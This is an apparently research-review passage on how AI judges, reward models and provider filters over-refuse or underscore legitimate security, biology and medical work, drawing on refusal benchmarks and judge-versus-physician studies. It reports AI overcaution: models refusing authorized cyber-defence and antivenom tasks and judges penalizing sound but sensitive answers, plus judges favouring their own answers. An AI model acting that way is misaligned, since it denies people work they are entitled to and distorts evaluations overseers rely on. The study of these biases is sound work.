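The standard formula for turning reward scores into a preference shows why the first test reveals so little about the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies most reward-model training, the probability that response A is better than response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

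$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose three branches compete in the login-page search. The first refuses and scores 0. The second recommends reading the code by hand and scores 4. The third writes the test program, which would settle the question, and should score 5. If the reward model subtracts 2 points from the third branch because it contains an exploit, that branch scores 3 and ranks below the second.

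| | Program preferred to refusal | Program preferred to code review |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 99% | 73% |
| With the penalty | 95% | 27% |

The penalty barely changes the first comparison. The program still scores higher than the refusal, so a benchmark would mark the reward model correct with or without the penalty. In the second comparison, the penalty reverses the result, and a search that kept only one branch would keep the code review.

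Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of accuracy scores in *Reward Auditor*. A reward model can choose correctly with very little confidence, and a benchmark that counts only right and wrong choices doesn't show this. They propose making a controlled change to each item, such as adding typing errors or altering the format, and measuring how far the model's confidence in the better response falls. Comparing each item with its own altered version makes it easier to distinguish a consistent drop from chance.

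The same approach could be used to study over-refusal. Researchers could take pairs of branches that specialists had ranked, rewrite the better one in less alarming words without changing its substance, and see whether the reward model's confidence in it rose. A consistent rise would show that the wording affected the score. To test whether the subject itself affects the score, they would need pairs of tasks matched for difficulty and quality, with one task in each pair from a sensitive field.

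*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether models can rank responses by how seriously they violate a safety guideline. This requires finer distinctions than choosing between an answer and a refusal, but the test always counts the safer response as correct. A judge could do very well on it and still mark down a sound security branch that violates nothing.

Most current judges can probably tell a useful answer from an unnecessary refusal. Little research has measured whether they score two useful answers fairly when one looks more dangerous. The study by Zheng and colleagues comes closest, because full and partial compliance both engage with the question. But the partial responses were deliberately evasive, so the two differ greatly in usefulness as well as sensitivity. The study's results are therefore compatible with the high benchmark scores.

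### Training with competing rewards

If a single score mixes how good the reasoning is with how safe it looks, one remedy is to reward the two separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* does this when training a model that reasons before it answers. On harmful prompts, the method rewards the reasoning for exploring the unsafe reading of the request, up to a limit, and rewards the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. The aim is for the model to work out what a request involves before deciding whether to refuse.

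The researchers first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole output. The reasoning became more harmful than the method required, even on ordinary prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training became stable when each reward applied only to its own part of the output. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size and type in the comparison. It performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method.

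A search could use a similar division, scoring unfinished branches only on their progress on the problem and checking safety once an answer is complete. A branch that passed through sensitive material could then still reach an acceptable answer. The paper doesn't test such a search, and its own training relies on judges, since the helpfulness reward averages scores from a Skywork reward model and GPT-5-mini. If those two undervalued help on sensitive subjects, the new model could learn to do the same, although the bias would seldom arise on the harmless prompts, which were mostly ordinary tasks.

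## Legitimate security and biology tasks that models turn away

Three studies from 2026 measured how often models refuse legitimate dual-use work in security and biology. In nearly all of their tests, the model had to do the work itself, so the results apply to judges only if models show the same tendency when judging.

### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests for help that defenders made to language models. The organisers had authorised the students' work, so the paper counts every refusal as a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the requests.

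Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would refuse. The differences between types of request are more useful. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about analysing logs.

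Alarming words explain only a small part of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 120 requests contained one of the eleven words, and that these accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals from the requests. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A classifier that used only whether a request contained attack words or a statement of authorization scored 0.572. Another used an embedding of the text, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It scored 0.827, so a request's general subject evidently mattered more than its individual words.

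If a judge reacts the same way, rewording a branch to avoid "exploit" would do little to protect it. The judge would also have more to react to than these models did. A student's request may only ask how an attack technique works, but the judge in the login-page search would read the request along with a working program that carries out the attack.

Telling the model that the work was authorized didn't help either. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or the competition's name, against 11.6% of the others. Among requests with attack words, they refused 50.0% of those that stated authorization and 28.7% of those that didn't, though the 50.0% seems to rest on only about ten requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat such statements as suspect because attackers often make false ones, or that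 a justification may mark the request as sensitive.

To test whether the statements caused refusals, the researchers had a model rewrite requests without them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the paper describes rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If the researchers left the others unchanged, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall could be ordinary variation between attempts.

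Even so, the result complicates the obvious remedy of telling the judge that the company owns the login page. A developer might try this because reward models in the study by Zheng and colleagues changed their scores sharply with the stated motive, but with some judges it could lower the exploit branch's score. The developer would have to score the same branches with and without the statement to find out.

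*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating a request on five properties instead of relying on stated intent, since attackers can hide their real intent. The properties include how much the answer would contribute to an attack and how often legitimate users need the same help. A judge could report such ratings separately from its quality score, so that a concern about risk would at least be visible.

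The refusal counts in the competition study are uncertain. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases, including "could be used for", which can easily appear in a full answer. In a sample of 200 responses checked by hand, the phrase search labelled 50% as refusals and human annotators labelled 35%. The two agreed on 80%, which implies 35 false alarms and five missed refusals. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds. But the sample had a far higher share of flagged responses than the full data. If the same error rates apply throughout, the missed refusals would roughly cancel the false alarms, and the overall rate would stay near 12%. Attack words would then about double the refusal rate, rather than multiply it by 2.7.

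A phrase search also can't find answers that leave out the useful details without saying so. When a model is answering questions, such omissions may be the closest equivalent to a judge giving good work a low score without explaining why.

### The same task with different proteins

*RefusalBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, comes closer to isolating the effect of the subject. It contains 141 prompts about protein research in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set share a task, such as designing a molecule that binds to a target, and differ only in the target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version and has higher biological risk in the borderline and dual-use versions. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models and used a panel of other models to label the responses. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company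 Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of the time.

A high refusal rate could mean that a model is good at spotting danger or that it refuses almost everything. To tell these apart, the researchers used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{dual-use}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{benign})$$

The score is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, whether it refuses everything or nothing. The public leaderboard uses a second version, in which the researchers replaced the dual-use prompts with 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. The table gives both scores for a selection of models.

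| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J, dual-use prompts | J, clearly dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
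| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results depend heavily on the version used. It refused the clearly dangerous requests but helped, at least partly, with most of the dual-use ones. The researchers prefer the dual-use version because it is the harder test. But its prompts keep a legitimate research context, so refusing legitimate research scores as a success. The benign refusal rate and the last column are better guides for choosing a judge for dual-use work.

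A judge with a low J could also distort a ranking less than one that separates risk levels well. If Kimi K2.6 carried its indiscriminate refusals into scoring, it would probably mark down every branch about protein design by a similar amount, and the ranking would hardly change. A model like Grok 4.20 reacts much more to some targets than to others, so if it did the same when scoring, it could push branches about the riskier targets below the rest.

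Often, though, the type of task matters more because all the branches in a search concern the same protein. On the benign prompts, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and 100% of requests to make a protein more stable. A single search could easily include all three kinds of task. If the judge's scores followed the same pattern, the search would shift from redesigning the protein towards predicting its structure, even if redesign were the better approach.

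Refusal rates can also change from one version of a model to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts, Opus 4.7 refused more than three-quarters, and Opus 4.8 refused 57%. However, the researchers replaced two of the three labelling models before testing Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was stricter than the earlier versions but did no better on the dual-use prompts, because those versions already refused them all.

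*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 144 biology prompts that experts considered safe to answer, and most models answered more than 98% of them. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 each answered about 98% or more, although both had refused most of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 76.3%, and its refusals clustered on topics close to dangerous ones.

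The main reason is probably that the safe prompts in *BioTIER* were mostly short and conceptual, whereas the prompts in *RefusalBench* involve practical design work. A branch in a scientific search usually looks more like a *RefusalBench* prompt, so a model's willingness to answer biology questions is poor evidence that it would treat such a branch fairly.

### Where the refusals come from

After adjusting for task type and risk level, *RefusalBench* found that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The estimate is imprecise because only four of the models were Anthropic's. An analysis that allows for this gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 78.

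The researchers attribute this effect to the access path, which is everything a request passes through, including any filters the provider runs before or after the model. They don't attribute it specifically to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Part of their evidence is that 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models received the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests that the refusals were a few stock responses. But the uniformity is partly due to the coding procedure, which automatically gave this code to any response the provider's system had blocked.

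A test that varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, is more convincing. One version told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone make harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro, which had refused almost nothing, then refused 86.7% of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the benign prompts both with this instruction and with no system prompt. The instruction should have made Claude more cautious if the model itself was making the decision, but it might not affect a filter trained to detect dangerous biology.

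When another version told the model that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Sonnet's refusal rate on benign prompts rose to 61.7%. This resembles the competition result and comes from a much newer model, but it is based on only 12 prompts. If a filter made these decisions too, then filters as well as models can refuse more often when users state their credentials.

Marshall and colleagues found a change in the access path when they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same prompts in May and July 2026. Its refusal rate on the high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, though the model's name stayed the same. None of the refusals in May came from the API, the interface through which programs reach the model, but almost all of those in July did.

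A filter blocks material without scoring it, so the high refusal rates of Claude models in *RefusalBench* are weak evidence of how those models would score a biology branch that reached them. The Nova Pro result is more relevant because it suggests that a model that almost never over-refuses could become a very cautious judge if instructed to avoid risk when grading.

### Doing a task and deciding whether to accept it

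*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents, which are models that can read files and run tools over many steps. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard. In one routine task, the agent designs small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers might when developing an antivenom. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is a toxin.

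The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and harness, the software that gives the model its files and tools. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues don't consider every refusal of a routine task wrong, because developers may reasonably set different thresholds, but a system that refuses antivenom research more readily than toxin production is cautious about the wrong tasks.

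The two refusal rates were closely correlated across the combinations (r = 0.91). The researchers take this as a sign that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, since it would also appear if some systems were stricter about everything. The higher rate on routine tasks is better evidence, because those tasks use more alarming words but are less dangerous.

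These results come from the direct framing, in which the agent is given a task to do. The study also used an accept-or-refuse framing, in which the agent is told that the task may or may not raise a biosecurity concern. Instead of doing the task, the agent must decide whether to accept or refuse it and give one or more reasons from a fixed list. It therefore judges the task, but not anyone's work on it.

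The results for GPT-5.5 on the routine tasks allow a comparison. "Neither" is the remainder, and may include some technical failures.

| Outcome for GPT-5.5, routine tasks | Told to do the task | Told to accept or refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's filter blocked it | 40% | 40% |
| Model refused it | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 56% | 40% |

The filter blocked the same share in both framings, so it evidently reacted to the material rather than to the model's task. Telling a judge that it is only grading would probably not get a branch past this kind of filter.

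Of the tasks that got past the filter, the model itself refused about one in 15 when it had to do them and one in three when it had to judge them. Each task was run three times, so these rates correspond to roughly seven and 37 refused runs. The difference is unlikely to be chance, even though repeated runs of a task tend to agree. One might have expected fewer refusals when judging, since deciding whether a task is acceptable doesn't help anyone carry it out.

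The instructions probably account for much of the increase. They raise the subject of biosecurity and list possible concerns, which encourages the model to look for one. They also force a choice, whereas in the direct framing an agent with doubts could give a vague or heavily qualified answer, which the study would count as accepting. The harness may also have contributed, because the 20% comes from GPT-5.5 in a harness called PI, while the paper doesn't attribute the 4% to either of the two harnesses it used with that model.

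The extra caution doesn't seem to have helped the models catch many more hazardous tasks. In the accept-or-refuse framing, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of them, compared with 13% in the direct framing. A refusal counted in the accept-or-refuse framing only if the agent also named a suitable reason, so those figures may understate how often the models objected. Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary because the filters left few runs in which a model made the decision. Still, for GPT-5.5, the change of framing appears to have added more false alarms than detections.

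A judge told to consider safety as well as quality is in much the same position as these agents. For such a judge, GPT-5.5's 20% is a better guide than its 4%, and a developer who checked only whether the model would do the work could badly underestimate the problem. The comparison fits less well for a judge asked to rate only correctness.

LatchBio, the company where several of the benchmark's authors work, later tested Grok 4.6 and found that nearly all its refusals came from the model rather than a filter. Grok 4.6 was the only model tested that refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. Its refusals appeared to depend on the purpose of the experiment, as it helped to neutralise a toxin but not to redesign one.

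This kind of habit could affect the model's scores because it comes from the model itself, not a separate filter. If Grok 4.6 carried it over intact, the harm to legitimate branches might be limited, since the model takes the work's purpose into account. But a model that answers more than half of the routine tasks could still refuse many of them.

### Refusing a task and marking down a branch

Even the accept-or-refuse framing covers only whether anyone should do a task. A judge in a search rates how good a branch is after the system has accepted the task and another model has written the branch. Refusing to score the branch wouldn't prevent anyone from writing it, but a low score would steer the search away from it, so training against assisting harm could plausibly still affect the score.

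Models can apparently classify material that they would often refuse to write. Marshall and colleagues labelled the answers in *BioTIER* with a panel of three models that included Claude Haiku 4.5. When Haiku had to answer the benchmark's high-risk prompts itself, it refused 41.1% of them. Yet the panel reached a consensus on about 96% of the answers it labelled, which would have been difficult if one member had often declined to take part. But the panel only had to decide whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, and a model could do that reliably while still rating the same answer too low for quality.

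Researchers sometimes remind a judge that it is only classifying existing text and is not being asked to carry out the request. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) includes this reminder in its judge's instructions for assessing harmful answers. The judge was DeepSeek V3.2, which refused less than 1% of the prompts in *RefusalBench*, so the reminder may have been unnecessary. A model that refuses more often would be a better test of whether the reminder has any effect.

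The matched prompts in *RefusalBench* could help measure the remaining gap. Specialists could write a sound research plan for the benign target in each set, adapt it to the other two targets, and confirm that all three plans were equally good. A model would then score each plan for quality alone. If the dual-use plan consistently scored lower, the difference would be the penalty for its subject. Repeating this with several models would show whether those that refuse more also mark down dual-use plans more. Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B would be good models to start with because they are at opposite ends of the refusal range and have downloadable weights, so researchers could run them without a provider's filter.

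## Model graders of medical answers compared with physicians

Researchers have directly compared model judges with experts on the same answers in medicine, but rarely in security or biology. A judge that rewards caution more than physicians do might favour an answer for adding a warning, referring the patient to a doctor or leaving out detail. Few of the medical comparisons were designed to test for this preference, but several recorded the direction of the judges' errors.

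### Short exam answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models filled in the missing term in 3,800 exam questions. Ten physicians split most of the marking, while each of nine model judges marked all 19,000 answers. Raters could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide.

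The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, a physician's kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.694 with the majority of all ten, and the weakest judge, a small Gemma model, reached 0.327.

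Kappa treats strict and lenient errors alike, so it can't show whether a judge is too cautious. In the study, four of the five judges that had also written answers were lenient toward their own, marking them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth marked its own answers correct 4 points less often than those judges did.

Physicians abstained more as the questions got harder, from a median of 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether abstaining would have prevented errors, so the right abstention rate is unknown. The judges evidently seldom refused to grade, but there is little in exam questions to make a model refuse.

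*TAF-MED* (2026) used more sensitive material, namely conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. Its judge returned a valid label for all 12,000 responses, with none blocked. Those labels concerned safety, so they don't show how the judge would have scored quality.

### What an answer leaves out

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, 2026) asked whether judges notice when a medical answer omits something important. One of their datasets contains 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed the omissions in each answer and rated their severity. By their ratings, 34% of the answers were incomplete, meaning they had at least one omission that was more than minor.

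Three judges rated the same answers on a three-point scale for missing content and a five-point scale for potential harm. In a second version of each prompt, the researchers added worked examples and told the judge to actively search for omissions. The table shows the share of answers each judge called incomplete, calculated from the paper's recall (the share of incomplete answers caught) and precision (the share of flagged answers that were incomplete).

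| Judge | Three-point scale | Three-point, told to search | Five-point scale | Five-point, told to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 0% | 42% | 15% | 71% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 1% | 13% | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45% | 73% | 90% | 97% |

GPT-5 Mini was stricter than the clinicians under every prompt, and OpenBioLLM was always more lenient. Llama was stricter under some prompts and more lenient under others. None of them reliably identified incomplete answers. Their AUC on this dataset was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

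Some of the strictness came from the five-point scale. An accurate answer that didn't explain what to do if symptoms persisted was supposed to get a 3, and the researchers counted anything below 4 as incomplete. A judge with no safety training would also mark down answers that lacked this advice if it followed the scale.

DeLucia and colleagues then had GPT-5 Mini classify the disagreements across both their datasets. When a judge was stricter than the clinicians, it had usually flagged an omission they considered inessential (50–81% of cases, depending on the rubric). When a judge was more lenient, it had usually missed an omission.

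Two of the less common errors more closely resemble a preference for caution. Some judges penalized an answer for lacking emergency warnings when the question involved no emergency. Others accepted a general "consult your doctor" in place of specific safety advice, which rewards a referral that withholds detail. The category for this second error made up at most 12% of the lenient errors under any rubric, but that figure is uncertain because the paper describes the category in two different ways.

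When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns only 24.6% of the time. A search that uses the judge's critique to write the next step would often revise the wrong part of the answer.

### Treatments that need a doctor's review

Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, report a very high rate of over-refusal, but they use the term differently. They wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment, and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to label the treatment supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to assess from the information given. "Partially supported" meant that the drug suited the tumour but an oncologist should review the plan, for instance because the patient was very frail. Across four prompts per model, the judges missed this label in 83.3% to 100%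 of the 60 cases where it applied.

This measure counts both lenient and strict errors. With a checklist prompt, GPT-4o called 31 of the 60 treatments supported (too lenient) and 29 unsupported (too strict). The strict errors would matter in a search because the judge rejected reasonable treatments that only needed review.

On the clearer cases, GPT-4o was more often too strict than too lenient. With the same prompt, it gave about a quarter of the fully supported treatments a more cautious label, but approved only 1.7% of the unsupported ones. This may be the best evidence of overcaution in the medical comparisons, although GPT-4o is an old model and the cases were artificial.

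The cause could still be a lack of knowledge, which can make even a program with no safety training overcautious. Ashrafi and colleagues also built a rule-based checker that uses no language model to reach its decisions. When they removed five tumour profiles from its database, its accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9% because it relabelled supported treatments as lacking information.

Such a problem would not show up in the study's overall safety score. A judge that labelled every treatment unsupported would earn at least 80 of the 100 points, more than the 76.4 that GPT-4o earned with a basic prompt.

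### Referrals and evasive answers

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares GPT-4o's and clinicians' ratings of chatbot conversations with users who might be suicidal, a subject where safety training could easily affect a judge's scores. GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' consensus in 13.3% of ratings of whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, and milder in 5.3%. This difference is the closest thing to a measured preference for referrals, and it is fairly small.

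However, GPT-4o was more often too lenient than too harsh when grading whether the chatbot had checked if the user was in danger. Checking for danger is also cautious behaviour, so a general preference for caution should have made the judge strict on both.

Judges can also mistake evasion for a proper refusal. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test of whether models give in to simulated emergency patients, three model judges and two physicians classified 95 conversations by whether the model gave in, declined appropriately or avoided the issue. By majority vote, the judges labelled no conversations as avoidance and more as appropriate refusals than either physician did. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 7.4% of conversations as avoidance, which was within the physicians' range, but the other two never used the label and outvoted it. Declining was the right response in these conversations, so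 the result doesn't show that the judges would prefer an evasive answer to a useful one.

Comparisons on broader questions of safety have had mixed results. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of models to score health agents that talk to patients and book their appointments. The panel's scores were usually within a point of the clinicians' on a five-point scale, but the panel tended to be stricter on clinical safety and on triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care. It was also stricter on workflow accuracy, which includes whether the agent booked the appointment it said it had, so some of its strictness was not specific to safety.

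In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians in grading whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty. The comparison covered only 50 items, and the two clinicians agreed on 74% of them.

### Length and authorship

The clearest biases in medical judging have no obvious connection with safety. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not vary clearly between medical specialties.

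Longer answers also ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling of length after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Judges that prefer length could rank an answer higher for adding warnings, but they would rank it lower for leaving out useful detail. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so some of the longer ones may have ranked higher because they were better.

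If one model writes every branch, its preference for its own work should make little difference to the ranking, but it could matter in a search that combines several models. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to familiar style or reasoning, and cautious answers might be familiar to a model trained to write them. The study did not test this, though it would fit the effect of added apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found.

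Differences in strictness between judges can look like favouritism. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers the mental health conversations in HealthBench, three judges appeared to favour or penalize their own models, but the effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for each judge's overall strictness. The judges still ranked the 20 models almost identically. A uniformly strict judge could still cause a search to discard more answers if the search drops everything below a fixed score.

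*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that model judges relied more than medical experts did on whether an answer's wording matched the reference answer. This could put an unusual but correct search branch at a disadvantage, whatever its subject.

### What the lack of evidence is worth

None of these studies measured whether judges score sound medical answers lower because the subject is sensitive, or higher because they withhold safe detail. The two reviews of the field show little sign that researchers have looked for either effect. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, 36 of which did not test for any bias. Its list of eight biases includes answer length and position, but not a preference for warnings, referrals or refusals. The closest item is severity calibration,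 which no study had tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies and lists similar risks, such as favouring longer answers or related models.

A bias toward refusals could also have gone unnoticed because many medical benchmarks leave the judge little discretion. In HealthBench, the judge checks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. A refusal meets few of them, so it scores low even if the judge is biased toward refusals. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Claude Opus 5 returned empty refusals to 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly about psychiatric medication or clinicians' own patients, and the judges scored these near or below zero. Refusals did much better in the Arena comparison, where the judges picked the better answer without such criteria. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because an empty refusal has no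 polite wording to reward.

DeLucia and colleagues found another sign that detailed criteria restrict a judge. Three judges' scores were fairly closely correlated (r = 0.68 to 0.77) when they applied HealthBench's ready-made criteria, but the correlations were low to moderate when the judges wrote their own criteria or used a general scale. If physicians' criteria ask for warnings, a judge that follows them will still reward caution, but only as much as the physicians intended.

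Broad criteria offer much less protection. When Ansari and colleagues gave their judges five general headings, including accuracy and completeness, the judges favored their own answers by 1.22 positions, compared with 1.26 without any headings. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a paper on conversations with users showing signs of psychosis, suggests that overly broad criteria may explain why an earlier mental health study found so little agreement between judges and people.

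Nobody can prepare a physician's checklist for every branch the system might propose, so most searches would have to rely on broad criteria or let the judge write its own. Good agreement with physicians on a benchmark like HealthBench is therefore weak evidence that a judge would be fair in a search.

Questions about exam terms and approved lung cancer drugs contain little that a safety-trained model would treat as risky. Questions about overdose thresholds or ending a pregnancy would be a harder test. The test would be stronger if physicians wrote two equally accurate answers to each question, one with the specific figures and one that referred the patient elsewhere. Physicians and model judges could then score both answers, and a judge that favoured the referral more than the physicians did would be biased towards refusal.

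Such a test would need separate scores for safety and usefulness. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used physicians' ratings of 110 cases to calibrate a model judge of clinical second opinions on each criterion separately, because a judge can match physicians overall and still be too strict about safety.

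## When the judge gives no score or is replaced by a weaker model

The model judges in the medical comparisons almost always returned a grade. On other material, a provider's filter may block the call to the judge, and the search program then receives no score or a score from a different model. The program can then drop a good branch that the intended judge never assessed.

### Missing grades in a benchmark

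In the Manacá evaluation, the Claude judge refused to grade any of the six models' answers to two safety questions. The comparison was still fair on the other four questions, but the averages were less certain than they looked. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports an average of 9.00 on a scale from 1 to 10 for the project's final model and 9.75 for Tucano2-qwen, another Portuguese-language model. With grades for the two missing questions, the first average could have been anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3 and the second anywhere from 6.8 to 9.8, so either model could have come out ahead. The project's reports now show the number of graded questions beside each average, along with the number of times the judge refused.

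The refusals probably came from a classifier, not the judge model. Each response gave "refusal" as its stop reason, the field that records why the output ended. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, models since Claude 4 return this value when classifiers intervene. A classifier reacting to the question would also explain why the candidates' answers made no difference.

A sensitive subject doesn't always lead to a block. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to label responses to spoken and written requests about subjects such as criminal planning, illegal weapons and self-harm. Checked against 250 responses labelled by hand, its labels of safe, controversial or unsafe had a macro F1 of 0.79, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Yet OpenAI's moderation had rejected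 every attempt to use the same model as a grader on HealthBench's medical conversations. A developer would have to test the judge with the actual prompts to find out which ones get through.

In a search, a filter may block some branches and not others, so the missing scores can change the ranking directly.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has described the filters around Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026, in unusual detail. According to Anthropic, they are separate, smaller AI systems that check both requests and outputs and stop Fable 5 from responding when they detect possible misuse. In Claude's apps, a flagged request triggers a fallback. Similar filters may also explain the refusals that *RefusalBench* attributed to the access path of earlier Claude models.

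At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier. The resulting 85% drop in biology fallbacks came largely from everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results, and from educational and clinical ones. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the company said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A search over protein designs would probably have gained little from the update.

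Anthropic's definition of a false positive is also narrower than over-refusal. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts a blocked use as a false positive only if it did not intend the classifier to block that use. It intends to block dual-use research, so blocking a legitimate virologist's dual-use work doesn't count as an error. The classifier could therefore block a lot of legitimate biology research and still have a low false positive rate.

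In a security search, the classifiers may treat branches differently. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists building exploits among the requests that fall back to another model, and warns of high fallback rates even for routine security work. In the login-page search, Fable 5.1 might score the branch that reads the code while Opus 4.8 scores the branch that writes the test program.

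Fable 5.2, which came out in November, keeps this arrangement. In most Claude applications, flagged security requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The page doesn't list the biology topics that trigger a fallback, but its benchmark results suggest the safeguards affect performance much more in some fields than in others. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research by agents, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. For protein design and two security tests, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score.

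Organizations doing legitimate work can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programs, one for security and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company recently expanded both. A developer with this access could score the same branches with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and measure how much the filters change the ranking.

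### A refusal that looks like a success

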